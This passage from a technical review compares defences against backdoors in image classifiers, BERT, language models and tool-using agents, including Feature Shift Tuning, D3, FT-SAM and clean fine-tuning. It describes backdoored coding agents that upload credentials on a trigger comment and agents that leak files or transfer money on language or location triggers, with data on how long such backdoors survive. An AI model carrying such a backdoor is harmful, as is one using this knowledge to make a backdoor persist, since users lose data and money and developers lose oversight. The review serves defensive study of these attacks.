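Both groups succeeded at the one poisoning rate they both tested. Sha and colleagues never tried less than 10%, so their results don't cover the case where Min and colleagues failed. They also had up to 50 times as much clean data, and their peak learning rate was 100 times the rate they give for the original training, while Min and colleagues stayed below the original rate. Neither group tried super-fine-tuning on a model with 1% poisoning and 1,000 clean pictures, so a high enough peak learning rate might have worked there too.

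With 5,000 clean pictures and a peak learning rate of 0.1, super-fine-tuning left Blended at 95.4%, yet Min and colleagues removed the same attack at the same poisoning rate with a fifth of the data and a lower learning rate. Momentum may explain some of the difference. If Min and colleagues used the same momentum here as for Feature Shift Tuning, a learning rate of 0.03 could move the weights about as far as 0.3 would without momentum. They may also have trained for more steps. Their resets ran for 100 epochs on 1,000 pictures, which is about 800 updates, while super-fine-tuning's ten epochs at high learning rates on 5,000 pictures come to about 200.

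### Resetting layers in BERT

A defender can also reset layers below the head. To defend BERT against NeuBA, Zhang and colleagues reset the pooler (a small layer between the last transformer layer and the classifier), the last transformer layer, or both, and then fine-tuned on clean data. Resetting the pooler alone worked best.

| Task | Attacker's label | ASR without reset | ASR with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
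| Film reviews | Positive | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Film reviews | Negative | 93.0% | 7.2% |
| Toxic posts | Toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% |
| Toxic posts | Not toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Emails | Spam | 99.2% | 26.7% |
| Emails | Not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% |

After the reset, performance on clean text stayed within half a point of its earlier level, but some labels were much better protected than others. In VGGNet, resetting the last layer left nearly every ASR at 100%, and resetting more layers harmed clean performance. Zhang and colleagues infer that the NeuBA backdoor is mainly in the top layers of BERT and in lower layers of VGGNet.

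An attacker who expects a reset can plant the backdoor in lower layers. Clean fine-tuning weakened Li and colleagues' layerwise attack on BERT only in the top few layers. They did not test resets, but resetting the pooler or the last layer would leave the attacker's changes to the lower layers intact.

Zhang and colleagues tested only classification and noted that text-generating systems, such as chatbots, still needed study. Resetting the output layer of such a system would be much more drastic than replacing a classifier head, because the layer scores every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens, the layer has about 524 million weights, and the model would have to relearn them all before it could write a sentence.

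## Deliberately shifting the learned features

An image classifier with a new head often keeps its backdoor because the head can relearn the old mapping from features that have hardly changed. Freezing a random head forces the features to change but lowers accuracy. Min and colleagues developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to change the features with less loss of accuracy. It trains the whole network, including the head, and penalizes the new head's weights for pointing in the same direction as the old head's.

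### The objective

FST replaces the head with random weights, as FT-init does, and then minimises

L_D(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖.

Here θ is the weights of the feature extractor, w is those of the new head and w_ori is those of the original, backdoored head. L_D is the usual loss on clean pictures, and minimizing it preserves accuracy. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ multiplies each new head weight by the old weight in the same position and adds up the results. It is positive when the two heads point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. α sets how much the inner product counts relative to the clean loss.

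The constraint keeps the new head the same length as the old one. Otherwise, the penalty could decrease without bound as w grew longer in the direction opposite to w_ori, and would eventually dominate the clean loss. If both heads have length C, their inner product is C² cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between them, so the penalty depends only on that angle.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of clean pictures.
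2. Calculate the gradient of the clean loss for the extractor and the head, and add αw_ori to the head's gradient.
3. Move both sets of weights at learning rate η.
4. Rescale the head to length C.

The penalty's gradient is αw_ori at every step, regardless of the input images, so each step subtracts ηα times the old head's weights from the new head's. The penalty doesn't apply to the extractor, whose features change only because the clean loss rises as the head becomes less aligned with them.

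### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two classes and two features, φ, and its head is a single vector w. A positive score wᵀφ means class 0, and a negative one means class 1. The old head is w = (1, 0). Clean pictures of class 0 have features (2, 0), and those of class 1 have (−2, 0). The trigger gives a picture of class 1 the features (2, 0), so the model puts it in class 0.

FST starts with a random head of the same length as the old one, say (0.6, 0.8), at 53° to it. If ηα is 0.2 (unrealistically large, to make the movement visible), the penalty alone moves the head to (0.4, 0.8), and rescaling makes this (0.45, 0.89), at 63° to the old head. Further steps might turn it to (−0.6, 0.8), at 127°. The old features would then give the wrong answers, since a class 0 picture scores −1.2. The clean loss can fall again if the head turns back, which the penalty opposes, or if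 the features move. The clean gradient pushes class 0 features in the direction of w and class 1 features in the opposite direction. The table shows the result after the features of each class have moved three units.

| Picture | Old features | Score with old head | Score with new head | New features | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.2 | (0.2, 2.4) | 1.8 |
| Class 1 | (−2, 0) | −2 | 1.2 | (−0.2, −2.4) | −1.8 |
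| Class 1 with trigger, features stay | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.2 | (2, 0) | −1.2 |
| Class 1 with trigger, features follow class 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.2 | (0.2, 2.4) | 1.8 |

If the triggered features stay where they were, the new head puts the picture in class 1, the correct class. If they move along with those of class 0, the backdoor survives. The objective doesn't determine which happens, because training includes no triggered pictures. But there is some reason to expect the first outcome. Class 0 in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes, so the clean gradient strengthens the network's response to wings but not to a patch.

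A more direct method would push the backdoor's features away from those of class 0, but a defender can't compute the backdoor's features without the trigger. Min and colleagues use the old head as a proxy. The backdoor worked, so triggered pictures must have had features that the old head scored highly for the attacker's class. Turning every class's weights away from their old direction lowers that score, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class. The proxy is crude because the old head also gave high scores to real members of class 0, and the clean loss has to repair the resulting damage.

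### Results on image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues ran FST on the same 1,000 clean images as the simpler procedures, but for only 10 epochs, or about 80 updates. They tested six standard attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%, plus Adaptive-Blend at 0.3%. The table gives averages over the attacks that worked on each network, with FT-init for comparison.

| Dataset | Network | ASR before | ASR after FT-init | ASR after FST | Clean accuracy before and after FST |
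|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 43.9% | 0.52% | 94.1 / 93.1% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 82.1% | 67.0% | 0.41% | 97.4 / 96.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Swin, pretrained | 95.4% | 1.9% | 0.19% | 85.2 / 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin, pretrained | 87.4% | 0.38% | 0.34% | 85.4 / 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 34.9% | 2.68% | 93.8 / 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-161 | 89.3% | 35.3% | 2.72% | 89.0 / 86.7% |
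| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 90.1% | 40.7% | 6.18% | 91.5 / 87.2% |

On ResNet-18, FST lowered accuracy by about one point and removed the label-consistent backdoor that had survived FE-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that attack's ASR fell to 0.3%. On GTSRB, the ASR had gradually risen again during the two simpler procedures, but it stayed low throughout FST.

These results don't depend on a high learning rate. On CIFAR-10, FST used the same low rate as FT-init and a tenth as many epochs, but left far less of the backdoor effect.

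On Swin, by contrast, FT-init already worked, and FST added little, probably because Min and colleagues set α to only 0.001, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Both methods lowered accuracy by about five points.

The weakest results were on VGG19-BN, even with the penalty on all the linear layers in the classifier. Adaptive-Blend's ASR there fell from 66.8% to 45.4%.

Some of the ASRs look too low. After FST, the ASR of BadNets on ResNet-18 was between 0.00% and 0.02%, far below the roughly 1% expected from a clean ten-class model whose mistakes are spread evenly across classes. The mistakes may be uneven, since few frogs, for example, look like aeroplanes (class 0). But the trigger may also still have an effect and now push pictures away from class 0, as in the third row of the two-dimensional example. A picture pushed away from class 0 may still end up in a wrong class. Min and colleagues measured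 only ASR and clean accuracy, so their results don't show how many triggered pictures regained their correct labels.

### Adaptive attacks and ablations

FST reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Adaptive-Blend, which is designed to keep triggered features from separating from clean ones, to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.4% to 0.7% on GTSRB. A related attack, Adaptive-Patch, became harder to remove as the number of correctly labelled triggered pictures in its training data rose from 150 to 450. Its ASR after FST rose from 0.3% to 5.4%, even though its ASR before FST fell from 96.8% to 54.2%.

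Min and colleagues also built a version of the Bypass attack, in which the attacker controls training and uses a second network to make triggered and clean features hard to tell apart. After FST, its success rate was below 1%. All three attacks target defences that look for separate clusters of features. None is designed to survive a forced change to the classification head's weights, so they test FST less severely than the word "adaptive" suggests.

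Varying α provides the clearest evidence that the penalty matters. With α at zero, FST is close to FT-init. As Min and colleagues raised α to 0.1, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets and Blended dropped quickly below 5%. Higher values kept it below 4% and reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The norm constraint made training steadier and faster, especially in recovering accuracy. FST also reduced the overall ASR to below 2% with only 50 clean images.

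### Pushing the weights away from their starting point

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* builds on the finding that ordinary fine-tuning stays in a region of low backdoor loss. The evidence comes from measuring that loss along a straight line through the weights before and after fine-tuning, θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init). At t = 0 the model is untreated, at t = 1 it has had ordinary fine-tuning, and at t = 2 every weight has moved twice as far. The backdoor loss stayed low up to t = 1 for three of the four attacks and rose substantially beyond it.

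This fits the disturbance argument, under which doubling the distance should roughly quadruple the rise. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) therefore maximises the distance from the original weights, on the condition that the clean loss stays below a limit ε. The version used in practice minimises

−d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ max(0, L_D − ε),

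where θ_s is a chosen subset of the weights and d is the ordinary straight-line distance. With ε = 0.1, the clean loss stops counting once the model gives the correct labels a probability of about 90%. After that, only distance matters. D3 measures distance on a few layers because moving every weight far away could make the model overfit its small clean dataset. It also fixes the norm of those layers, since multiplying a head by ten would move it a long way without changing any prediction.

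The experiments used the linear layers for θ_s, and this makes D3 very similar to FST. If both heads have length C,

‖w − w_ori‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩.

Lowering the inner product is then the same as increasing the distance. In a ResNet, the head is the only linear layer, so D3 and FST push the same weights in the same direction. They differ mainly in how they balance this push against the clean loss.

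Their results are similar too. With 5% of CIFAR-10 as clean data and a poisoning rate of 10%, D3 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended from 99.9% to 0.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 96.1%. D3 reduced clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.3%. The ASRs of BadNets, LF, WaNet and Inputaware all fell to 1.3% or less. D3 also worked with 2,500 generated images, which could help defenders who have no trustworthy data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the three attacks tested had ASRs between 0.2% and 1.3% after D3.

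The balance between distance and accuracy depends on λ. This table gives averages for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with Blended shown separately.

| λ | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy | ASR for Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 90.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 92.4% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 92.5% | 23.4% |

Raising λ from 10 to 40 improves clean accuracy by less than half a point but brings back nearly a quarter of the Blended backdoor, so a defender who chose λ by clean accuracy alone would pick the worst setting in the table.

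### Seeking flatter solutions

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning puts no explicit pressure on the head or on distance. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call their version FT-SAM. Its objective is

min over w of max over ε of L_D(w + ε), where ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

FT-SAM looks for weights whose loss on clean data stays low even after the worst displacement within a bound ρ. Here, w denotes all the network's weights, and ε is a small displacement of them, not a limit on the loss. T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so larger weights may move further.

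Each step first moves the weights uphill by about ρT²g/‖Tg‖, where g is the clean gradient. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. If a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.1 have the same gradient, the T² factor moves the first 100 times as far uphill as the second.

Displacing the weights restores some of the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. On a loss of ½cu², where u is a weight's distance from the minimum, a weight 0.01 away has a gradient of 0.01c. Moving it another 0.1 away raises the gradient to 0.11c, 11 times as large. A higher curvature c makes the step larger, so the weights tend to leave sharp minima.

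Zhu and colleagues scaled the displacement by weight size because they had found that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger weights. To identify those neurons, they compared each neuron's activation on clean and triggered pictures, which a defender could not do. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed these neurons, and their gradients were as small as those of other neurons. FT-SAM shrank weights throughout the layer and changed the largest ones most.

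With 5% of the training data as clean data and a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks, FT-SAM left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 2.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Mean accuracy was about 92% for both. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM left an ASR of 1.2%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 55.8%. With 1% of CIFAR-10 as clean data, the ASR after FT-SAM was 5% or lower for all ten attacks.

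Other groups obtained weaker results with FT-SAM than Zhu and colleagues, who report an ASR of 4.9% for Blended on CIFAR-10. The D3 experiments give 11.6% at the same poisoning rate. Min and colleagues found 14.6% to 40.8% at lower poisoning rates, and a mean of 22.1% over all their attacks. They also used less clean data and, because the original code wasn't yet available, a simplified version of the method, so the difference isn't due to the poisoning rate alone.

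Researchers also disagree about FT-SAM's drawbacks. Karim and colleagues criticise it for lowering clean accuracy and needing two passes through the network at each step. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), the default settings reduced accuracy on ImageNet200, a 200-class dataset, to 46.5%, so the experimenters shortened training to 25 epochs.

### Features, distance or sharpness

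FST is meant to work by moving the features, D3 by moving the weights far enough, and FT-SAM by leaving a sharp minimum. One experiment in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* helps to distinguish the last explanation from the other two. The attacker plants the backdoor with sharpness-aware training, so the model already sits in a flat region, and a larger attacker budget makes that region flatter. The table gives the ASR after each treatment.

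| Attack | Attacker's budget | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 26.3% | 17.7% | 0.8% |
| BadNets | 3 | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| Blended | 1 | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 3 | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 1 | 15.9% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 3 | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

FT-SAM did worse as the starting region became flatter, as expected if it depends on sharpness. D3 removed the backdoor at every budget, so removal can't require leaving a sharp minimum. Flatness also made the backdoor harder to remove with ordinary fine-tuning, as the disturbance argument predicts.

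Distance alone can't be the full explanation either, because the weights can move far without changing what the network computes. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next would move the weights a long way but leave every output the same, whether or not the input contains the trigger.

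FT-init starts with a head that is already far from the original. In a head with 5,120 weights, a random replacement of the same length is almost exactly at right angles to the original, which puts it about 1.41C away. The maximum distance is 2C, when the new head points in the opposite direction. FT-init still left nearly half the backdoor effect on CIFAR-10. However, the head can turn back towards its old direction during training, and Min and colleagues don't report how far away it ended up.

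Results on VGG19-BN give some support to the idea that features matter most. The backdoor survived when FST's penalty covered only the last layer, but mostly disappeared when the penalty covered all the linear layers. In the first case, the earlier linear layers may have adapted to the new head, leaving the features beneath them largely unchanged.

These experiments don't separate the effect of moving the features from the effect of moving the weights in a useful direction. On a ResNet, D3 and FST push the same head in the same way, so comparing them doesn't distinguish the effect of distance from that of features. The straight-line experiment is a better test of distance because it extends an existing change to the weights without singling out the head, but going twice as far along that line probably moves the features further too.

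A more informative experiment would apply FST, FT-SAM and fine-tuning at a high learning rate to the same backdoored models, then measure how far the weights moved, how much the features of clean images changed and how sharp the clean loss was afterwards. The measurement that best predicts the remaining ASR across all three methods would point to the best explanation. For now, the α results show that turning the classifier head helps, most likely because it moves the features.

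### Later tests

*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) provides the most direct recent check on FST. FST reduced every existing attack in the paper's comparison to a single-digit ASR, which independently supports the results of Min and colleagues. The paper's own attack, whose trigger differs from picture to picture, kept an ASR of 31% to 100%, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate. It also survived pruning until almost all of a layer's 512 filters were gone, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. This suggests that the backdoor shares much of the network with the clean task. If so, its features may move along with those of the attacker's class when FST turns the head, as in the fourth row of the two-dimensional example, although the pruning result alone can't establish that they do.

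It is also uncertain whether these methods work on larger datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. It also reports about 2,800 experiments with a selection of defences. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which works on the training data before training, combined a low ASR with good accuracy. Every other defence tested either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

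Abad and colleagues did not test FST, D3 or FT-SAM, so their results don't refute any of the three. But Tiny-ImageNet, the largest dataset in the main FST experiments, has only 200 classes, and FST already lowered accuracy there by more than five points.

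## Clean training in language models and tool-using agents

Feature Shift Tuning and D3 modify the last linear layers of a classifier. A language model that generates text has no comparably small classification layer, so researchers have mostly tested simpler methods, such as further training on clean text or on clean examples of the model's task.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues ran an early test on GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These models can do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. To plant a backdoor triggered by a single token, the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary and triggered examples of one classification task. They also penalised distance from the pretrained weights to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows the results of training a backdoored GPT-Neo-2.7B on three ordinary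 text collections.

| Model | ASR | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, before the attack | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Backdoored, then OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| Backdoored, then BooksCorpus (books) | 6% | 87% |
| Backdoored, then Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 37% | 73% |

The attacker's fine-tuning had added 91 points of attack success rate (ASR) and 10 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning on BooksCorpus removed all of the added ASR and 6 points of the added accuracy, while fine-tuning on OpenWebText removed 84 points of ASR and 7 of accuracy. Training on general text reinforces neither the attacker's rule nor the extra skill at the task, and the model lost most of both.

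Erasure here means that the model goes back to behaving roughly as it did before the attack. That requires a clean earlier state, which the pretrained Swin had in the image experiments and the ResNets did not. The penalty on distance may have made the return easier for GPT-Neo by keeping the poisoned weights close to the clean ones. But the table includes only behavioural measures, and very different weights can produce the same ASR and accuracy.

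Wikitext-103 doesn't fit this account well. After training on it, the model kept a third of its backdoor, with an ASR 31 points above the pretrained level, and its accuracy was 10 points below the pretrained level. Kandpal and colleagues nevertheless describe the three collections as giving similar results.

They also found that 500 steps were enough, however long the attacker had spent training the backdoor into the model. GPT-Neo's pretraining took 400,000 steps, so removing the backdoor took about 0.1% as many. Planting a sentiment backdoor in GPT-J had lowered its score for translating German from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The removal results cover only the attacked task, so they don't show how removal affects other abilities or whether training on general text repairs this kind of damage.

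### Continued pretraining

Removal was much slower in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In its main experiments, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters were pretrained from scratch on data with poisoned documents scattered at random. The poison was meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were too few.

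These experiments suggest that clean pretraining is slow to undo poisoning, although they did not test removal. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so about a billion clean tokens separated one poisoned document from the next. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the gap was about 48 million. If clean text quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the attack should have been much weaker with the longer gaps, but it worked about equally well. Larger models may learn more from each document, which would hide some of the erasure. However, the attack's success also changed little when the researchers kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of clean data fourfold.

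They tested removal on a different model, Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, they trained it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of Pythia's full pretraining.

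The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how many poisoned samples each poisoned batch had contained and how often such batches had appeared. In one of the three mixtures, it fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps (6.3 billion tokens). The researchers decline to infer a rule from three mixtures, but the crossing curves show that neither the starting ASR nor how fast it falls at first reliably predicts how much of a backdoor will remain.

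In a separate run, they trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then completed the remaining 995 steps on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For example, if the first 10 steps had removed 5 percentage points, the first 100 would have removed about 10 and the first 1,000 about 15. They used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, which probably contributed to the slow decline, since backdoors in BERT also lasted longer at low learning rates.

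Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so during clean pretraining, while the real trigger lost its effect slowly. A defender searching with approximate triggers would therefore have found the backdoor more easily before the clean training than after. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it, because the model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight of them.

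The GPT-Neo and Pythia results may differ for several reasons. Kandpal and colleagues planted their backdoors in GPT-Neo by fine-tuning the pretrained model on one classification task, while the Pythia backdoor was planted during pretraining and applied to any kind of text. The step counts are also hard to compare, since the amount of text per step can vary widely.

### Clean fine-tuning after the poison

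The same researchers had more success with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't, then continued with harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. With 32 examples per step, this took about 3,100 steps. (The paper gives 32,000, which is probably a misprint.)

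This removal may have badly damaged the model's ordinary performance. In a separate check, fine-tuning the original Llama on 1,000 clean examples reduced its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 95% to 50%. The model also refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, compared with 6% before. The ARC-Easy score fell partly because the model had trained on free-form answers and struggled to reply with a single letter. But if 1,000 examples can do this, the effect of 100,000 on ordinary performance needs checking before the removal counts as a success.

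The researchers also tested what they call simulated alignment, using German questions with English answers. None of these examples contained the trigger, but they trained the model directly against the backdoor's output. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the ASR, and with at least 100 it was below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had already received ordinary instruction training. A defender could copy this method only by guessing what the backdoor does. Safety training against harmful answers might similarly weaken a backdoor meant to produce them, but it would not necessarily affect one that sends a file to the wrong address.

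### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents with a backdoor of that kind, in which a comment in the code made the agents upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server. They planted this behaviour with 1,000 full-weight updates. To imitate a developer who adopts the model without knowing about the backdoor, they then trained it on 5,000 successful repairs of software bugs. This training took 3,000 updates, or almost five passes over the examples, at the same learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor. They followed it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely.

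| Model | ASR before SFT | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor at every size, with no sign that the largest model retained more of it than the others. But even a low ASR can be serious for an agent, which may read dozens of files in one job, because the attacker needs only one leak to get the credentials. If each encounter with the trigger had an independent 7% chance of success, 20 encounters would give the attacker a 77% chance of at least one success. Encounters within one job are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

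The model's ability to solve software problems did not return to its earlier level. This table gives the share of 300 benchmark tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original | Backdoored | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The two smaller models could not solve any tasks at first, and at each stage they either improved or stayed level. The 30B model lost four-fifths of its ability when the backdoor was planted, and the clean training that followed did not restore it. In GPT-Neo, by contrast, training on books removed the backdoor and left the model slightly better at the task than before the attack. The 30B result is weak evidence about competent agents, because a developer who tested this model would probably have rejected it.

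Training on new examples lowered the ASR much more than further training on the old ones. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 repairs, and the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. From there, it stayed at 16% over 800 more updates on the old examples, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones.

This is the closest thing so far to a test of fresh data, which was missing from the earlier experiments where image models saw the same pictures at new angles. With the same learning rate and number of updates, training removed 3 points on old examples and 15 on new ones. By the end of the first extension, the model had seen each old example about ten times, so it probably fitted them well and had small gradients. But the new examples were failed repairs, while the old ones were successful. The new examples may have moved the weights further partly because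 the model learned something different from them, and perhaps something worse. Zhan and colleagues note that they did not establish whether the model kept its ordinary ability.

The percentages vary a lot between experiments. With the earlier, partly overlapping data split, SFT left an ASR of 49% in the 3B model and 40% in the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. The data that planted the backdoor shared only two identical examples with the developer's SFT data, so exact duplicates can hardly explain the gap, but it might be explained by the two datasets containing the same bugs with different repairs. An attacker can also considerably improve the backdoor's survival by preparing the model for clean training before releasing it.

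### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

RL can discourage an action only if the agent takes it during training. The training tasks had no triggers, and the backdoored agents never leaked credentials in 100 test cases without a trigger. RL therefore had no leaks to discourage. The reward depended on whether the agent fixed the bug, with partial credit for a patch similar to the correct one.

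RL could still have disturbed the backdoor by moving the weights, as clean SFT did, but its learning rate was at most 5e-7, a hundredth of the SFT rate, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. With an Adam-type optimiser, the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight can move in one update. Learning rate multiplied by steps was 2,000 times larger for SFT, or about 500 times larger if each RL step contained four optimiser updates. The small change in ASR may therefore have little to do with RL itself. SFT at the same learning rate as RL might have preserved the backdoor just as well.

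Zhan and colleagues also placed the trigger at the first possible point in the agent's work, where the agent has little preceding text to go on. In this setting, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. With 100 test cases, that is six more leaks, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors (treating the two tests as independent), so it could easily be chance. Under the earlier division of the data, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% in the same setting. This larger rise is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single run of RL. Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

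### Installing a second backdoor

Huang and colleagues tried to remove an unknown backdoor, A, by installing a known one, B, and then training the model to ignore B. This is not purely clean-data fine-tuning, because half of the examples in the first stage contain B's trigger and B's own harmful action, though none of the defender's data contains A's trigger or A's harmful action. The paper describes B's response as benign in several places, but in the experiments it comes from the same list of malicious actions as A's, such as sending a file to an outsider or transferring money.

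The agents used Qwen3-8B and worked with software tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. Their triggers were features of the request or its context: the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a very formal style. Huang and colleagues trained A for four passes through its data, then B for two, usually at the same learning rate. They ran 115 such sequences with different pairs.

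| Fate of A after installing B | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| Unclassified because B failed to install | 15 |

These figures are counts that add up to 115. B installed successfully in exactly 100 runs, so the first four counts are also percentages of those runs. The paper's headline figure of about 56% erased "across 115 experiments" is correct only as a share of those 100 runs. As a share of all 115, it would be 49%.

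It is uncertain how much of this erasure was due to B. The other half of the training data consisted of ordinary examples, which may also have contributed. Any further training changes the weights, and SFT on clean repairs had removed most of the backdoor in the coding agents. Without a control that trains the same models on ordinary examples alone for the same number of updates, the experiments can't show whether a second backdoor works better than clean data.

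The examples used to teach A, which another language model (the teacher) had written, also seemed to affect how long A lasted. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had persisted most strongly and planted them again with examples from a different teacher. The new versions also started at 100% ASR, but installing B erased four of them, whereas the old versions had survived at 54% to 77%. This fits the finding by Zhan and colleagues that backdoors with the same ASR can differ in strength. But choosing the strongest survivors exaggerates the effect, since some had probably survived partly by luck and might have done worse in any second run.

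Huang and colleagues then trained the model to unlearn B, using requests that contained B's trigger but received an ordinary response. In one version, the response completed the user's task. In the other, it acknowledged the trigger, declined the harmful action and then completed the task. A's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs after the first version and in 14 of 18 after the second. In many of these runs, A had already stopped working before the unlearning began, so the totals overstate how often unlearning removes a working backdoor. Still, most of the backdoors that had survived the installation of B disappeared at this stage.

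One possible reason is that both backdoors depend on the same learned response, in which an unusual feature makes the model abandon the user's request. Training the model out of this response for B would then affect A too. Some support comes from models in which Huang and colleagues planted two to four original backdoors at once. When they trained a model to ignore one, ASR fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 others. Backdoors planted together were also harder to remove by installing B alone, which erased only 28 of 78.

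### Rerouting

In a rerouted backdoor, the model still reacts to A's trigger but no longer performs A's action. It may perform B's action instead. Huang and colleagues could see this because they had trained the agents to write a fixed phrase on recognising a trigger. All the language triggers shared one phrase, "Language trigger detected!", while the location triggers shared another.

One pair shows how the change might happen. Backdoor A made the agent leak a file when the user wrote in Chinese. Backdoor B made it transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese. Both went through the same phrase:

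- Before B, a Chinese request led to the phrase, and the phrase led to leaking a file.
- Training on B taught the model that the phrase leads to transferring money.
- If the Chinese request still produces the phrase, it can now lead to a money transfer.

The results partly fit this explanation. When A and B had the same type of trigger, A's own action never persisted by the table's definition. Among the rerouted cases, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in 6 of the 10 same-type pairs, but in only 2 of the 9 pairs with different types.

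B's action fully took over in only 8 of the 19 cases. For pairs with different types of trigger, the median rate of B's action was zero, so the model usually produced the recognition phrase for A's trigger and then did nothing harmful. "Rerouted" therefore covers both backdoors that gained a new harmful action and backdoors that lost their action but kept their recognition phrase. Some of the 56 "erased" backdoors were also rerouted, because A's trigger still set off B's action even though the phrase had disappeared. A strict count of erased backdoors would therefore be lower.

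The shared phrases probably made rerouting more common. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce that it had found a trigger, and two unrelated backdoors would be less likely to share such an obvious link. But the experiments show that a model can recognise a trigger without carrying out the action. After the version of unlearning that acknowledged B's trigger, all three models checked still recognised it every time but no longer carried out its harmful action.

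### Traces in the intermediate layers

Huang and colleagues then looked inside a model with the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an intermediate layer makes more likely. A language model passes a vector of activations through its layers and turns the last one into a score for every token. The lens skips the remaining layers by approximating their effect with a matrix:

token scores ≈ U J h.

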